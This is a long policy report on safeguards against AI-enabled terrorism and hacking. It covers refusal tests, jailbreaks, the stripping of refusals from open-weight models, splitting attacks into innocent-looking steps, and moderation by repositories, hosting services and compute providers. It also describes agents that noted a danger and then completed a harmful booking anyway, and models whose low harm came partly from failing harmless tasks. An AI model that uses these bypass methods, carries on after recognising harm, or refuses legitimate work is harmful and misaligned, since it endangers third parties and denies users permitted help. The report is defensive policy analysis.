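*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) considers the extreme case that CSIS thinks people overrate. In a pre-mortem, planners imagine that something has gone wrong and work out what led to it. This one, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on October 15, 2026, traces how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two invented scenarios and nine predictions about how the first such attack may happen.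 The researchers intend all nine predictions to be falsifiable, a standard that most warnings in this debate don't meet. However, predictions about how an attack will happen are hard to check until there has been one.

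## Safeguards in the model and in the decision to release it

Tech Against Terrorism, which keeps the list of plots, has also tested how readily models help with such plots. That depends on the safeguards developers build in before release. Developers also decide whether and when to publish a model's weights. Researchers have tested whether models refuse requests related to terrorism, computer intrusion and biology, while the work on training data mostly concerns biology.

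### How models respond as released

In a July 2026 pilot, Tech Against Terrorism asked 23 open-weight and four closed models for help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 responses. The testers sent each request once, used no tricks to get round a refusal and never followed up. They wrote the requests in three versions with the same technical content, which stated a harmful purpose, a harmless purpose or no purpose.

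The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it. About a third of all responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would have turned up. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the stated purpose changed from harmful to harmless. A model cannot check who is asking, so a rule that stops everyone who lies about their purpose would also stop honest researchers. Some of that 42% therefore has to be accepted if models are to be useful to those researchers. The 17% is harder to excuse because those requests openly stated a harmful purpose.

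Refusal rates also varied by topic. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with agents and running operations autonomously. Developers seem to have trained their models to refuse the requests they expected and neglected these other topics, which an untrained person would need help with.

Tech Against Terrorism regards its figures as a minimum because real users try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting an answer, at least one of four attempts would succeed slightly more often than not. Attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses a topic once will often refuse it again, but the man who broke into 14 companies usually got past a block by rewording his request. The figures may still overstate the danger, because graders judged only the text of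 the responses, and the novices in Active Site's laboratory often could not turn a model's advice into a result.

The safer models included both open and closed ones. Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, did best, with China's MiniMax close behind. The pilot also included two stripped models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Good refusal training in an open-weight model may therefore stop someone who uses the model as released, but not someone who chooses a stripped copy.

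Whether a model refuses to help with computer intrusion depends heavily on how the tester presents the task. When CAISI asked GLM-5.2 30 questions with a plainly malicious purpose, the model refused most of them, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request to get past a refusal. But it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it to carry out as an agent. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a nonprofit, also saw no refusals from GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

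GLM-5.2 may mainly detect stated bad intent, which would explain these results. A request that only asks for a working exploit looks like ordinary security work, and criminals have no reason to disclose their intent. In biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than US models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

Later open-weight models had no stricter safeguards against hacking. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or intrusions in tests by AISI and CAISI, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's successor did not refuse either, and that it matched one of the leading closed models of June 2026 on three new simulated networks.

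Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 with systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and with training to reject malicious tasks (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). Of these protections, only the training comes with the model's weights.

Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic chose the techniques and knows its own defences, so their failure on Claude does not show that nobody can get past its safeguards. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests, in two other closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

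### Harm that an agent does not put together

A model can refuse a harmful task only if it connects what it is doing with the harm. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied this in agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The users in its 600 tasks are innocent, so it does not test misuse. In one task, the agent has to book a spa session for a client, and the danger is apparent only when information from two pages is combined. One page shows that the session takes place in a hot tub at 40 °C, and the other shows that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C.

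General-purpose open-weight models and Chinese companies' flagship models carried out the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When the user's instruction included a sentence stating the danger, the rate fell to between 1.1% and 22%. The agents had nearly always opened the page that contained the decisive fact. Models that reasoned before acting carried out the harmful action less often, but in many of their harmful runs they wrote down the conflict and then confirmed the booking anyway.

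The Claude and GPT models in the study caused harm in at most 3.6% of runs. In three of the five configurations tested, they completed only 24% to 66% of nearly identical harmless tasks, so their low harm rate was partly due to failing to finish tasks. One configuration of GPT-6.1 Sol caused harm in 3.6% of runs but completed 83.6% of the harmless tasks.

The study is relevant to misuse because an intrusion also consists largely of steps that look innocent individually. Che and colleagues met few refusals when they divided attacks into such steps. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that an agent may not connect the steps even when it can see all of them. However, the harms they studied concern facts about individual people, and a model might recognise an intrusion more easily.

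### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Once a model's weights are public, people can cheaply remove its refusal training. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally damaged a model's safeguards by training it further, and standard tests often missed the change. Licence terms offer little protection either. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Chinese users allegedly put its models to military use anyway.

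Data filtering aims to keep a model from learning dangerous material, so that it has none to share even if someone strips out the training that taught it to refuse. Before the model is trained, the developer runs a program over the training documents and discards those that contain such material.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on tests of this knowledge but as well as the others on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this retraining for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

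That is a substantial obstacle for a novice, who would have trouble collecting the right text, let alone training a model on it. But a skilled team could do this once and publish the result, as people do with stripped models. The experiment also used small models, so filtering may not work as well on one a hundred times larger.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use the missing information when it was supplied with the question, as a search tool might do. Most agents can search the web, so filtering protects best when the knowledge is hard to find online. How much of the necessary biology is hard to find remains in dispute.

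OpenAI tried a milder approach with gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company filtered out harmful text, especially about hazardous biology, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Halving the datasets seemed to make no difference. After similar further training, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way.

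One likely reason is that scientific texts repeat one another, so half of a large collection still contains most of the facts. The comparison is also loose, because the two models may differ in other ways. Wallace and colleagues find the result somewhat reassuring, because if removing half the data did not hurt the model, an attacker may not gain much quickly by adding more.

Filtering suits specialised biology because the most dangerous knowledge is in a fairly small literature that few customers ask about. It is less well suited to hacking, which depends on programming, one of the main things customers pay for. A model that can help programmers find and fix mistakes in code can also help attackers find them.

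Models also learn much of this skill through practice rather than from documents. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding security flaws in practice exercises, and the model's ability to build exploits then rose further than the company intended. Filtering documents would not have prevented this. Z.ai could have left out the security exercises, but practicing ordinary programming might still have taught the model some of the same skills.

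### Training that resists alteration

Developers could also leave the knowledge in the model but make its safeguards hard to remove. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who retrains the model for harm, and adjusts the weights so that these attempts fail. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that their version withstood much more retraining than earlier safeguards.

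Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined that method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes to the attack could defeat both. They concluded that such defences are very hard to test, and that a test can easily make them look stronger than they are. Part of the problem is that a developer has to settle on a defence before release, and attackers can then try new methods on the same weights for years.

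Tech Against Terrorism hopes for a model that would lose its useful abilities if anyone removed its refusals. In the summer of 2026, Tech Against Terrorism knew of no publisher of open weights that had convincingly demonstrated such a model, and of hardly anyone funding large-scale work on one.

### Testing the worst case before release

Even if a developer cannot make a model's safeguards last, it can test how dangerous the model would be without them. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train the model further but could not build one like it from scratch. They produced a version that hardly ever refused, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

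OpenAI rates a model's biological risk as "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The altered gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that had not reached that level. The altered model answered written biology questions very well but was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The novices in Active Site's trial could not reliably find such mistakes either, so the model would not have removed one of their main difficulties.

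Wallace and colleagues also asked what gpt-oss would add to the open-weight models already available. On most of the biology tests, at least one of those models scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. The researchers had not given the other models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated those models and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. But Tse and colleagues worry about this kind of comparison because it makes every release look harmless beside the last one.

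A worst-case test is limited by the methods the testers know. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by training GLM-5.2 further, and in the company's own tests this more than doubled the score on ExploitBench within about two months. A worst-case test of GLM-5.2 in June that didn't account for this possibility would have badly underestimated the model. Few attackers have Z.ai's staff and computing power, though some states do.

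This kind of testing is not routine. According to The Next Web, Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Tech Against Terrorism wrote in the summer of 2026 that no major laboratory publishing open weights had said whether its newest models would resist having their safeguards stripped. Government testers have not done this testing either. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusals in place, so its results show only how easily someone could misuse the model by asking.

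### Delayed release and early access for defenders

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026. During that time, Axios reports, the company let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying a release.

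Two weeks gives software makers little time to fix what Z.ai's partners find. Outside testers also needed longer. CAISI published its assessment on September 17, almost three weeks after the weights were due. Moonshot AI left even less time with Kimi K3, offering the model through its own service from July 16 and publishing the weights on July 27, four days after UK AISI and CAISI issued their preliminary assessment.

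Anthropic gave defenders a much longer head start. It launched Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for Mythos Preview, on April 7, 2026 (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 just over four months later. OpenAI and Anthropic also require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Unlike Z.ai's delay, this restriction has no fixed end.

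A head start helps only if people finish repairs in time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) cites a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Some repairs may be missing from the ledger, but the gap is so large that repairing flaws now seems slower than finding them. Longer early access would help most if somebody also paid people to write and install the repairs.

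Early access also depends on what competitors release. Anthropic could keep Mythos Preview from the public, but it could not stop Z.ai from publishing a model that was nearly as good at building exploits. *Beyond the Binary* proposed in July 2025 that developers release models in tiers and open them further only when they have credible evidence of safety. The proposal would need common standards, which did not exist at the time, so one company could publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous.

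### Government review

Governments have more power over closed models than over open ones, because no government can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. An executive order of June 2, 2026, told US agencies to set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release and a classified test of their hacking abilities. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

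A review before release is therefore more important for open-weight models, but The Next Web reports that the American review has so far left them out. Including them might not change much, because the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which have little reason to volunteer for a review in Washington. An American rule would mainly affect those who host the models or run them for customers.

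China has more direct control over these companies. On October 16 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and its commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

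If licensing came to include a test of what a model can do, China would have a pre-release review that its leading developers could not ignore. But licensing could equally be a formality. Graham Webster of Stanford told reporters that existing Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology.

### The argument over open release

Supporters of open models worry about who would control AI without them. According to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for openness is preventing a mass concentration of power. The American action in June made this worry concrete by barring foreign nationals everywhere from Anthropic's most advanced models. A week later, *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026)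 warned that further regulation might restrict or even ban open models, perhaps unintentionally.

They present open source as a safe way to build and share technology, and say it also drives economic growth. Their comparison with ordinary open-source software works well for transparency but less well for repair. When programmers find a dangerous flaw in a program, they can publish a new version, and everyone who installs it is safer. Publishing a better version of a model doesn't change the old copies, and anyone who wants the dangerous abilities will keep using those copies.

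Open-weight models also have everyday benefits. A hospital can run one on its own computers instead of sending patient records to another company. Researchers can examine and alter them in ways that closed models don't allow, and UK AISI lists some kinds of safety research as a benefit. Tech Against Terrorism is alarmed about stripped models but still says open models are among the most valuable developments in the field.

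Nobody has measured these benefits well. *Beyond the Binary* found few studies of what advanced open-weight models contribute and had to infer their value from open science and open-source software. Most of the benefits do not require a model that can break into a network. In biology, a developer may be able to publish a useful model without the dangerous abilities. Hacking ability is harder to separate because it is so close to ordinary programming ability, so keeping it out of public models could make them worse at programming.

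Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 against the July attack is the standard example of how open models help defenders. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, he says a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, which is too fast for a hospital to match.

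Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, makes a fuller case for the defenders. They outnumber attackers, have more processors, and can check their own software before releasing it. They are already losing, so they have a strong reason to adopt AI quickly. A skilled team with money can already break into any organisation, so AI adds little to the team's abilities. Saxe also notes that AI has been good at tricking people for several years without transforming crime.

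The point about skilled teams is fair, but it leaves out people without skill. If experts can already break in anywhere, the added danger comes from people who could not do it before, and defenders would face many more attackers. Saxe also expects attackers to avoid closed models because companies monitor them, but most of the offenders in the case reports so far used closed models. This weakens the claim that open-weight models are already the main tool of crime, and it also weakens the hope that monitoring alone will drive criminals away.

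Saxe concedes that attackers can make open-weight models more useful to them than closed ones by removing the models' safeguards and training them further. He still wants American companies to publish more open-weight models, because he thinks it would be risky for the United States to abandon that market. That reason concerns national competition and has no bearing on how safe any particular release is.

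Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned in August that open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* replied that the alarm might exceed the threat, since Kimi K3 had not fully taken over a target in any of 41 exploit-building tasks. That was reasonable evidence about Kimi K3, but it was out of date within weeks, after GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on Firefox and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a leading closed model from June.

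A commentary in Lawfare argues that this progress proves restricting models is "an unwinnable battle". It predicts that everyone will eventually have a model as capable as Mythos on a computer at home, and recommends that governments focus on strengthening computer security instead. Even if that forecast is right, delaying a release can still be worthwhile because it gives defenders more time to do this work. Toner calls this time the adaptation buffer, and UK AISI calls it preparation time. However, stronger computer security would do nothing to prevent misuse in biology.

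## Safeguards at model repositories, hosting services and agent software

Repositories, inference providers and other intermediaries can act after a model's release, when its developer no longer can. They can also act against a single file or customer. Most of the evidence on how well this works concerns sexual images, some concerns computer intrusion, and hardly any concerns biology.

| Company | What it can see | What it can stop |
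|---|---|---|
| Model repository | Files, their descriptions and the accounts that upload them | New downloads from its own site |
| Code host | Programs and how their makers describe them | New downloads from its own site |
| Maker of free agent software | Normally nothing once somebody has installed the program | Very little |
| Inference provider | Requests, replies and payments | A request, a reply or a customer |
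| Closed-model company | Requests, replies and payments | A request, a reply, a customer or the whole model |

One company may do several of these jobs. Hugging Face, the largest repository, also runs small AI applications called Spaces on its servers, so it can monitor and stop activity in them about as much as an inference provider can on its own service.

### What repositories prohibit and what they remove

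Hugging Face prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that generates malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, part of an archive of companies' terms. The company can remove such content or close the account that posted it. It also requires uploaders to reduce the risk that people will use their files to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

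It is unclear whether these rules cover stripped models, because removing a model's refusals does not necessarily mean designing it for break-ins. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as stripped. The developer of a program that removes refusals told him that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose maker advertised it for offensive hacking. In November, the same maker still had another stripped GLM-5.3 on the site, and other people were still advertising models for attacks. Hugging Face did not explain why it treated these models differently. It seems to have acted on how the maker described the model, but inconsistently.

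The remaining GLM-5.3 version was gated, meaning users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Accepting them does not show who someone is or what they plan to do, so this kind of gate is unlikely to stop anyone with bad intentions.

Repositories could look for stripped models themselves. Hugging Face mostly relied on users to report them when Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. The researchers started with 1,218 models that they knew to be uncensored. They used descriptions on the site to work out which models people had made from which others, and with what training data. A program then used these links to predict which other models lacked safeguards. It flagged 11,598 of 17,104 models. The researchers tested 84 of those at random and all were uncensored, so probably fewer than 4% of the flagged models were flagged wrongly. The 11,598 include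 models that never had safeguards to strip, such as a base model from the French company Mistral with over 19 million downloads.

An uploader could evade this search by giving a false description. Testing the models themselves would avoid the problem, but Lin and colleagues considered that infeasible because a model takes at least ten minutes to install and Hugging Face had about 700,000 language models in June 2024. The installations alone would take one machine about 13 years, but a thousand machines could finish them in less than five days. A university team could not run that many machines, but a large company perhaps could, although the biggest models need several chips each. The company could also start with the most popular models. Only 25 of the models that Lin and colleagues identified had more than a million downloads.

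Automatic checks on uploads are already normal. A partner of Hugging Face scans models for viruses and other code that could damage the user's device, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. The scans protect the person who downloads a model, but not the people that person might use it against.

Hugging Face has less excuse for the applications it runs itself. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European nonprofit AI Forensics asked the nine most popular image-editing tools on the site to undress a woman in a photograph. Seven did so in response to a plain request. Only 3% of the tools audited had any moderation (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Two days later, a US senator wrote to Hugging Face to ask how it had reviewed such tools before they went public (Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress,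 2026).

The researchers then built a prototype that tests the tools automatically. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) explain in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* that the test has to check both for nudity and for whether the person in the result is recognisably the person in the original photograph, because some people make sexual images with consent. They had put up image-editing tools of their own to see what people would request. Of the requests, 73% were sexual, and up to 4.5% targeted children. A moderation system on these tools would therefore have to handle abusive requests all the time.

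### Code hosts and makers of agent software

GitHub, the best-known site for sharing code, bans projects designed to use AI to make child sexual abuse material, extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. It judges each project in context, including how its makers have configured and marketed it. Lin and colleagues found 229 applications on GitHub that used uncensored models, and judged that 14 served malicious purposes. All 14 were for sexual role-play or stories, not hacking.

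Rules about a project's purpose do little to prevent intrusion, because criminals can use ordinary agent programs. An agent that can repair a company's server needs much the same tools as one that breaks into it. If the program is free and runs on the user's computer, its maker normally cannot see what it does. The maker could add cautious instructions, but a malicious user can delete them. Such instructions tended to reduce unsafe actions in the tests by Li and colleagues. In the OALABS case, the saved session records that exposed the man may have been more useful than any safeguard in the software.

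### Screening by the companies that run models

An inference provider can monitor a customer's requests throughout an agent's task. Mistral, which publishes models and also runs them for customers, reserves the right to monitor their use automatically, according to ConductAtlas. Z.ai's protections apply only on its own service, as The Next Web notes, so any other company that hosts Z.ai's models has to provide its own protections.

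A hosting service can use a safety classifier, a separate model that runs on the service's own computers, where customers cannot remove it. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (August 2026) announced one with 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single chip with 16 gigabytes of memory. The operator writes a rule in plain language as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence against a particular group. Shieldstral returns a score, and the operator chooses the score at which to block the text. The operator can add new rules without retraining the model.

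Mistral reports that its Shieldstral classifier matches models up to seven times its size at judging text. Those results concern content moderation, where the harm is usually visible in the text or picture. One step of an intrusion may look like ordinary programming, so a good score on hateful text is weak evidence that a classifier would catch a hacker. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* explains that operators have to run the classifier themselves. A provider that doesn't want to screen its customers can leave it out.

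Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider receives a million requests a day, 100 of them from attackers. If the classifier catches 90% of the attackers' requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 90 attackers' requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged requests comes from an attacker. Blocking them all would annoy thousands of customers, and having people read them all would be slow and expensive. A provider could do better by looking at several requests from one account together, since someone breaking into a network usually makes more than one suspicious request.

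Many of those false alarms would involve security professionals, who also look for flaws and write exploits. Other customers may be discussing an illness or a legal dispute and not want anyone to read the conversation. Automated screening is less intrusive if the provider runs the classifier on its own computers and keeps only the flagged exchanges, but customers have to trust the provider to do that. People who want complete privacy can run a small model at home. Strict screening might lead more of them, and some attackers, to do so, though neither group could easily run the largest models there.

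### Should duties follow the model?

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism proposed that safety duties apply to repositories, hosting platforms, infrastructure companies and inference providers as well as developers. It thinks inference providers are especially well placed to check customers who run models with their safeguards removed at scale. It also warns that a model's size is a practical obstacle only until somebody offers a version without safeguards as a service from a permissive country.

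The proposal puts the duty on companies that are able to act. De Gregorio (2025) similarly argues in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that some requirements, such as marking AI-generated content, should apply to the finished application rather than the model.

But checking only large customers would miss most novices, whose bills may be too small to stand out even after a long intrusion attempt. A duty limited to stripped models would also miss people who misuse GLM-5.3 as released. To catch novices, a provider would have to look at what customers ask for, whichever model they use.

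The supply chain can also include a website between the model's provider and the user. Lin and colleagues found 52 websites that offered chatbots and other services built on uncensored models, including ten that offered help with hacking or malicious code. If such a website rents its model from an inference provider, the provider's customer is the website, and the provider may never learn who the novice using it is. A duty that follows the model along this chain would have to require the website to check its users, or the provider to screen whatever passes through its service.

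Australia already enforces a version of this idea for sexual images. After eSafety raised concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms to require uploaders to reduce the risks of their models. It now has to enforce those terms whenever it learns of a breach, and eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million if a company does not comply with the country's online safety codes and standards. This shows a national regulator can influence a foreign repository. However, a duty to act on known breaches is weaker than a duty to look for them, and Hugging Face's new terms concern child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material, not hacking or biology.

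A developer can also impose duties through a licence. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets people use, alter and share the model, but some companies that sell access to it must make a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to TechInformed. Products above certain user or revenue thresholds must also carry Moonshot's branding. These conditions are commercial, but Moonshot could use such agreements to require screening. A screening requirement would not affect a person who runs Kimi K3 only for himself, because the licence exempts internal use.

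Licence terms often fail to restrain the people most likely to abuse a model. Of the 98 uncensored models behind the websites that Lin and colleagues examined, 25 had licences that prohibited commercial use, but the websites used them commercially anyway. A large inference provider has more reason to comply because it has a reputation and assets to lose.

### Verified users and shared warnings

A closed-model company can let people with a good reason use its models in ways it refuses to everyone else, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their registration schemes for hacking models. De Gregorio suggests a similar arrangement for open-weight models, in which most of the model is public but only people who have proved their identity can get the parts most useful for attacks. He admits that this would be technically difficult.

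Checking users in advance is the best answer to the objection that defenders and attackers ask for the same things. A company in the middle of an attack has no time to apply for an exemption. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI for much of its analysis of the July break-in. It might not have needed to switch to an open-weight model if it had already registered as a trusted user. Independent researchers and students would find it harder to qualify because they often have no employer to vouch for them. In biology, most people who need sensitive help probably work for a university or company that could vouch for them.

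Identity checks fail when the attacker uses somebody else's account, as the man in the OALABS case did. The company then has to notice a change in how the account is used. Unusual registrations can also be a sign of abuse, though MuleRun took months to work out what its user was doing.

A company that bans a customer for misuse protects only itself unless it warns the other platforms the customer uses. De Gregorio proposes that companies and governments quickly share information about AI-assisted attacks. Sharing customers' details would raise privacy concerns and could lock out an innocent person whose account was stolen. Sharing information about files is easier, since a repository can identify a banned model without revealing who downloaded it.

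### What happened after Civitai's ban

The best evidence on removing models comes from Civitai, a repository for image models. It was the main host of the deepfake variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*. In May 2025, Civitai banned models made to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes the decision to new laws and pressure from payment processors.

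Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, but its users had already begun to save copies. A reporter later found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face (404 Media, *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). That is at most about a tenth of the deleted models, but the share that survived is probably higher, because people may have kept private copies or uploaded them elsewhere. The saved models may also have been the most popular ones, in which case deleting the rest would have reduced total use by less than nine-tenths.

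The copies were harder to find than the originals. They had uninformative names on Hugging Face, so searching there for a celebrity's name did not find them. People had to know about a separate index that the uploaders maintained. This made the copies harder for newcomers to find but changed little for people already in that community.

Hugging Face could have blocked many of these copies. Civitai gave each file a digital fingerprint, and the reporter used a list of those fingerprints and other details to trace the files. Repositories that shared such a list could automatically reject exact copies, but not altered files.

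Language models have spread between sites too. Lin and colleagues found that 3,826 of the uncensored models on Hugging Face, or 33%, were also on at least one of five other platforms, where the descriptions named Hugging Face as the source. Removing a model from Hugging Face would leave these copies in place, but blocking it at upload might keep it from reaching some of the other sites. How quickly a repository acts therefore matters more than how many models it eventually removes.

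None of this shows how many abusive images Civitai's ban prevented. IWF's counts of child sexual abuse material are not a fair test, because the ban mainly affected models of adult celebrities. Australia's figures don't show how much abuse was prevented either. The provider of three "nudify" services, which had received about 100,000 Australian visits a month, blocked users there after a warning from eSafety. Three more services later withdrew, according to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia*. The regulator expects fewer children to be harmed, but users may switch to other services.

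### Does inconvenience stop beginners?

People who defend these measures accept that a skilled attacker will get round them, but argue that inconvenience matters most to people without skill, who may not know where else to look or how to alter a model themselves. Alan Woodward argues similarly in Stokel-Walker's article that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the finished models to everyone.

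In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue that making misuse more inconvenient reduces harm even when it cannot prevent it entirely. They compare two image models from 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, removed sexual material from its training data, screened requests and images, and suspended suspicious accounts. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular individuals. Four months later, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion with a filter that users could easily switch off, and altered versions became common tools for making such images. The comparison is good evidence that OpenAI's safeguards worked as a package, but weaker evidence for the effect of inconvenience alone, because Stable Diffusion was also trained on sexual images and anyone could retrain it.

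At first, people used Stable Diffusion mostly to make sexual images of celebrities. Abuse of private individuals spread after other developers released software that could learn a face from three to five photographs, along with programs that required no technical knowledge. Untrained people could already download the model, so its availability alone had not been enough to spread this abuse. If abuse grew because the work became easier, making it harder again should discourage some people. However, the models were also improving and attracting publicity at the time, so convenience cannot explain all of the growth.

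Evidence about intrusion is weaker. Hughes and colleagues concluded from forum complaints that safeguards put beginners off, but those complaints may be out of date. In RAND's trial, a researcher expected participants to continue after a refusal, so the trial did not measure how many would otherwise have given up. Nobody has yet compared what beginners do before and after a repository removes language models stripped of their safeguards.

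Skilled people can also spare beginners this inconvenience. Of the 32 relevant listings that Lin and colleagues found on three criminal forums, most advertised ready-made applications, and in the rest experienced users gave newcomers instructions for building their own. Beginners who pay for a finished service never have to search a repository, so removing models there would not inconvenience them. Safeguards would affect them only if applied to the service itself or to the company that hosts it.

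## Safeguards at computing providers

A website that offers a model stripped of its safeguards usually has to rent processors, and so does a person who wants to run a large model alone. The companies that rent them out could check who their customers are, keep records and close the accounts of those who do harm. Researchers and US officials have proposed rules requiring such measures, but mainly to deal with foreign hackers and companies that train very powerful models. The proposals are poorly suited to untrained people running downloaded models. Most concern computer intrusion or advanced AI in general, and hardly any concern biology.

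### A scheme borrowed from banking

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose that companies renting out advanced AI chips follow rules similar to those for banks, which have to establish who their customers are, find out who really controls a company's account and report suspicious activity. A provider would verify each customer and its owners, ask in general terms what the computing was for, and watch whether the use matched the answer. It would also keep records and report customers who fitted an official high-risk profile, for instance because the source of their money was unclear. Egan and Heim prefer this to relying on export controls alone, because a provider can switch off a customer's access at any time, while a government cannot take back an exported chip.

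These duties would apply only to customers above a threshold, which Egan and Heim suggest setting initially at about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4. Few customers would reach it, so the scheme should be fairly cheap to run. Egan and Heim acknowledge that it would miss less advanced models that malicious people could already use, and they leave those to other safeguards. They also leave out inference, the running of a trained model, which is what someone with a downloaded model needs the processors for.

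Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, give providers four jobs: protecting the models on their servers from theft, keeping records, verifying customers and their activities, and enforcing rules. They consider record keeping highly feasible, since providers already collect much of the data for billing. Closing an account is also easy. But to block a specific model, such as one stripped of its safeguards, a provider would currently have to look at the customer's code or data. Like Egan and Heim, they limit their proposal to the most advanced AI.

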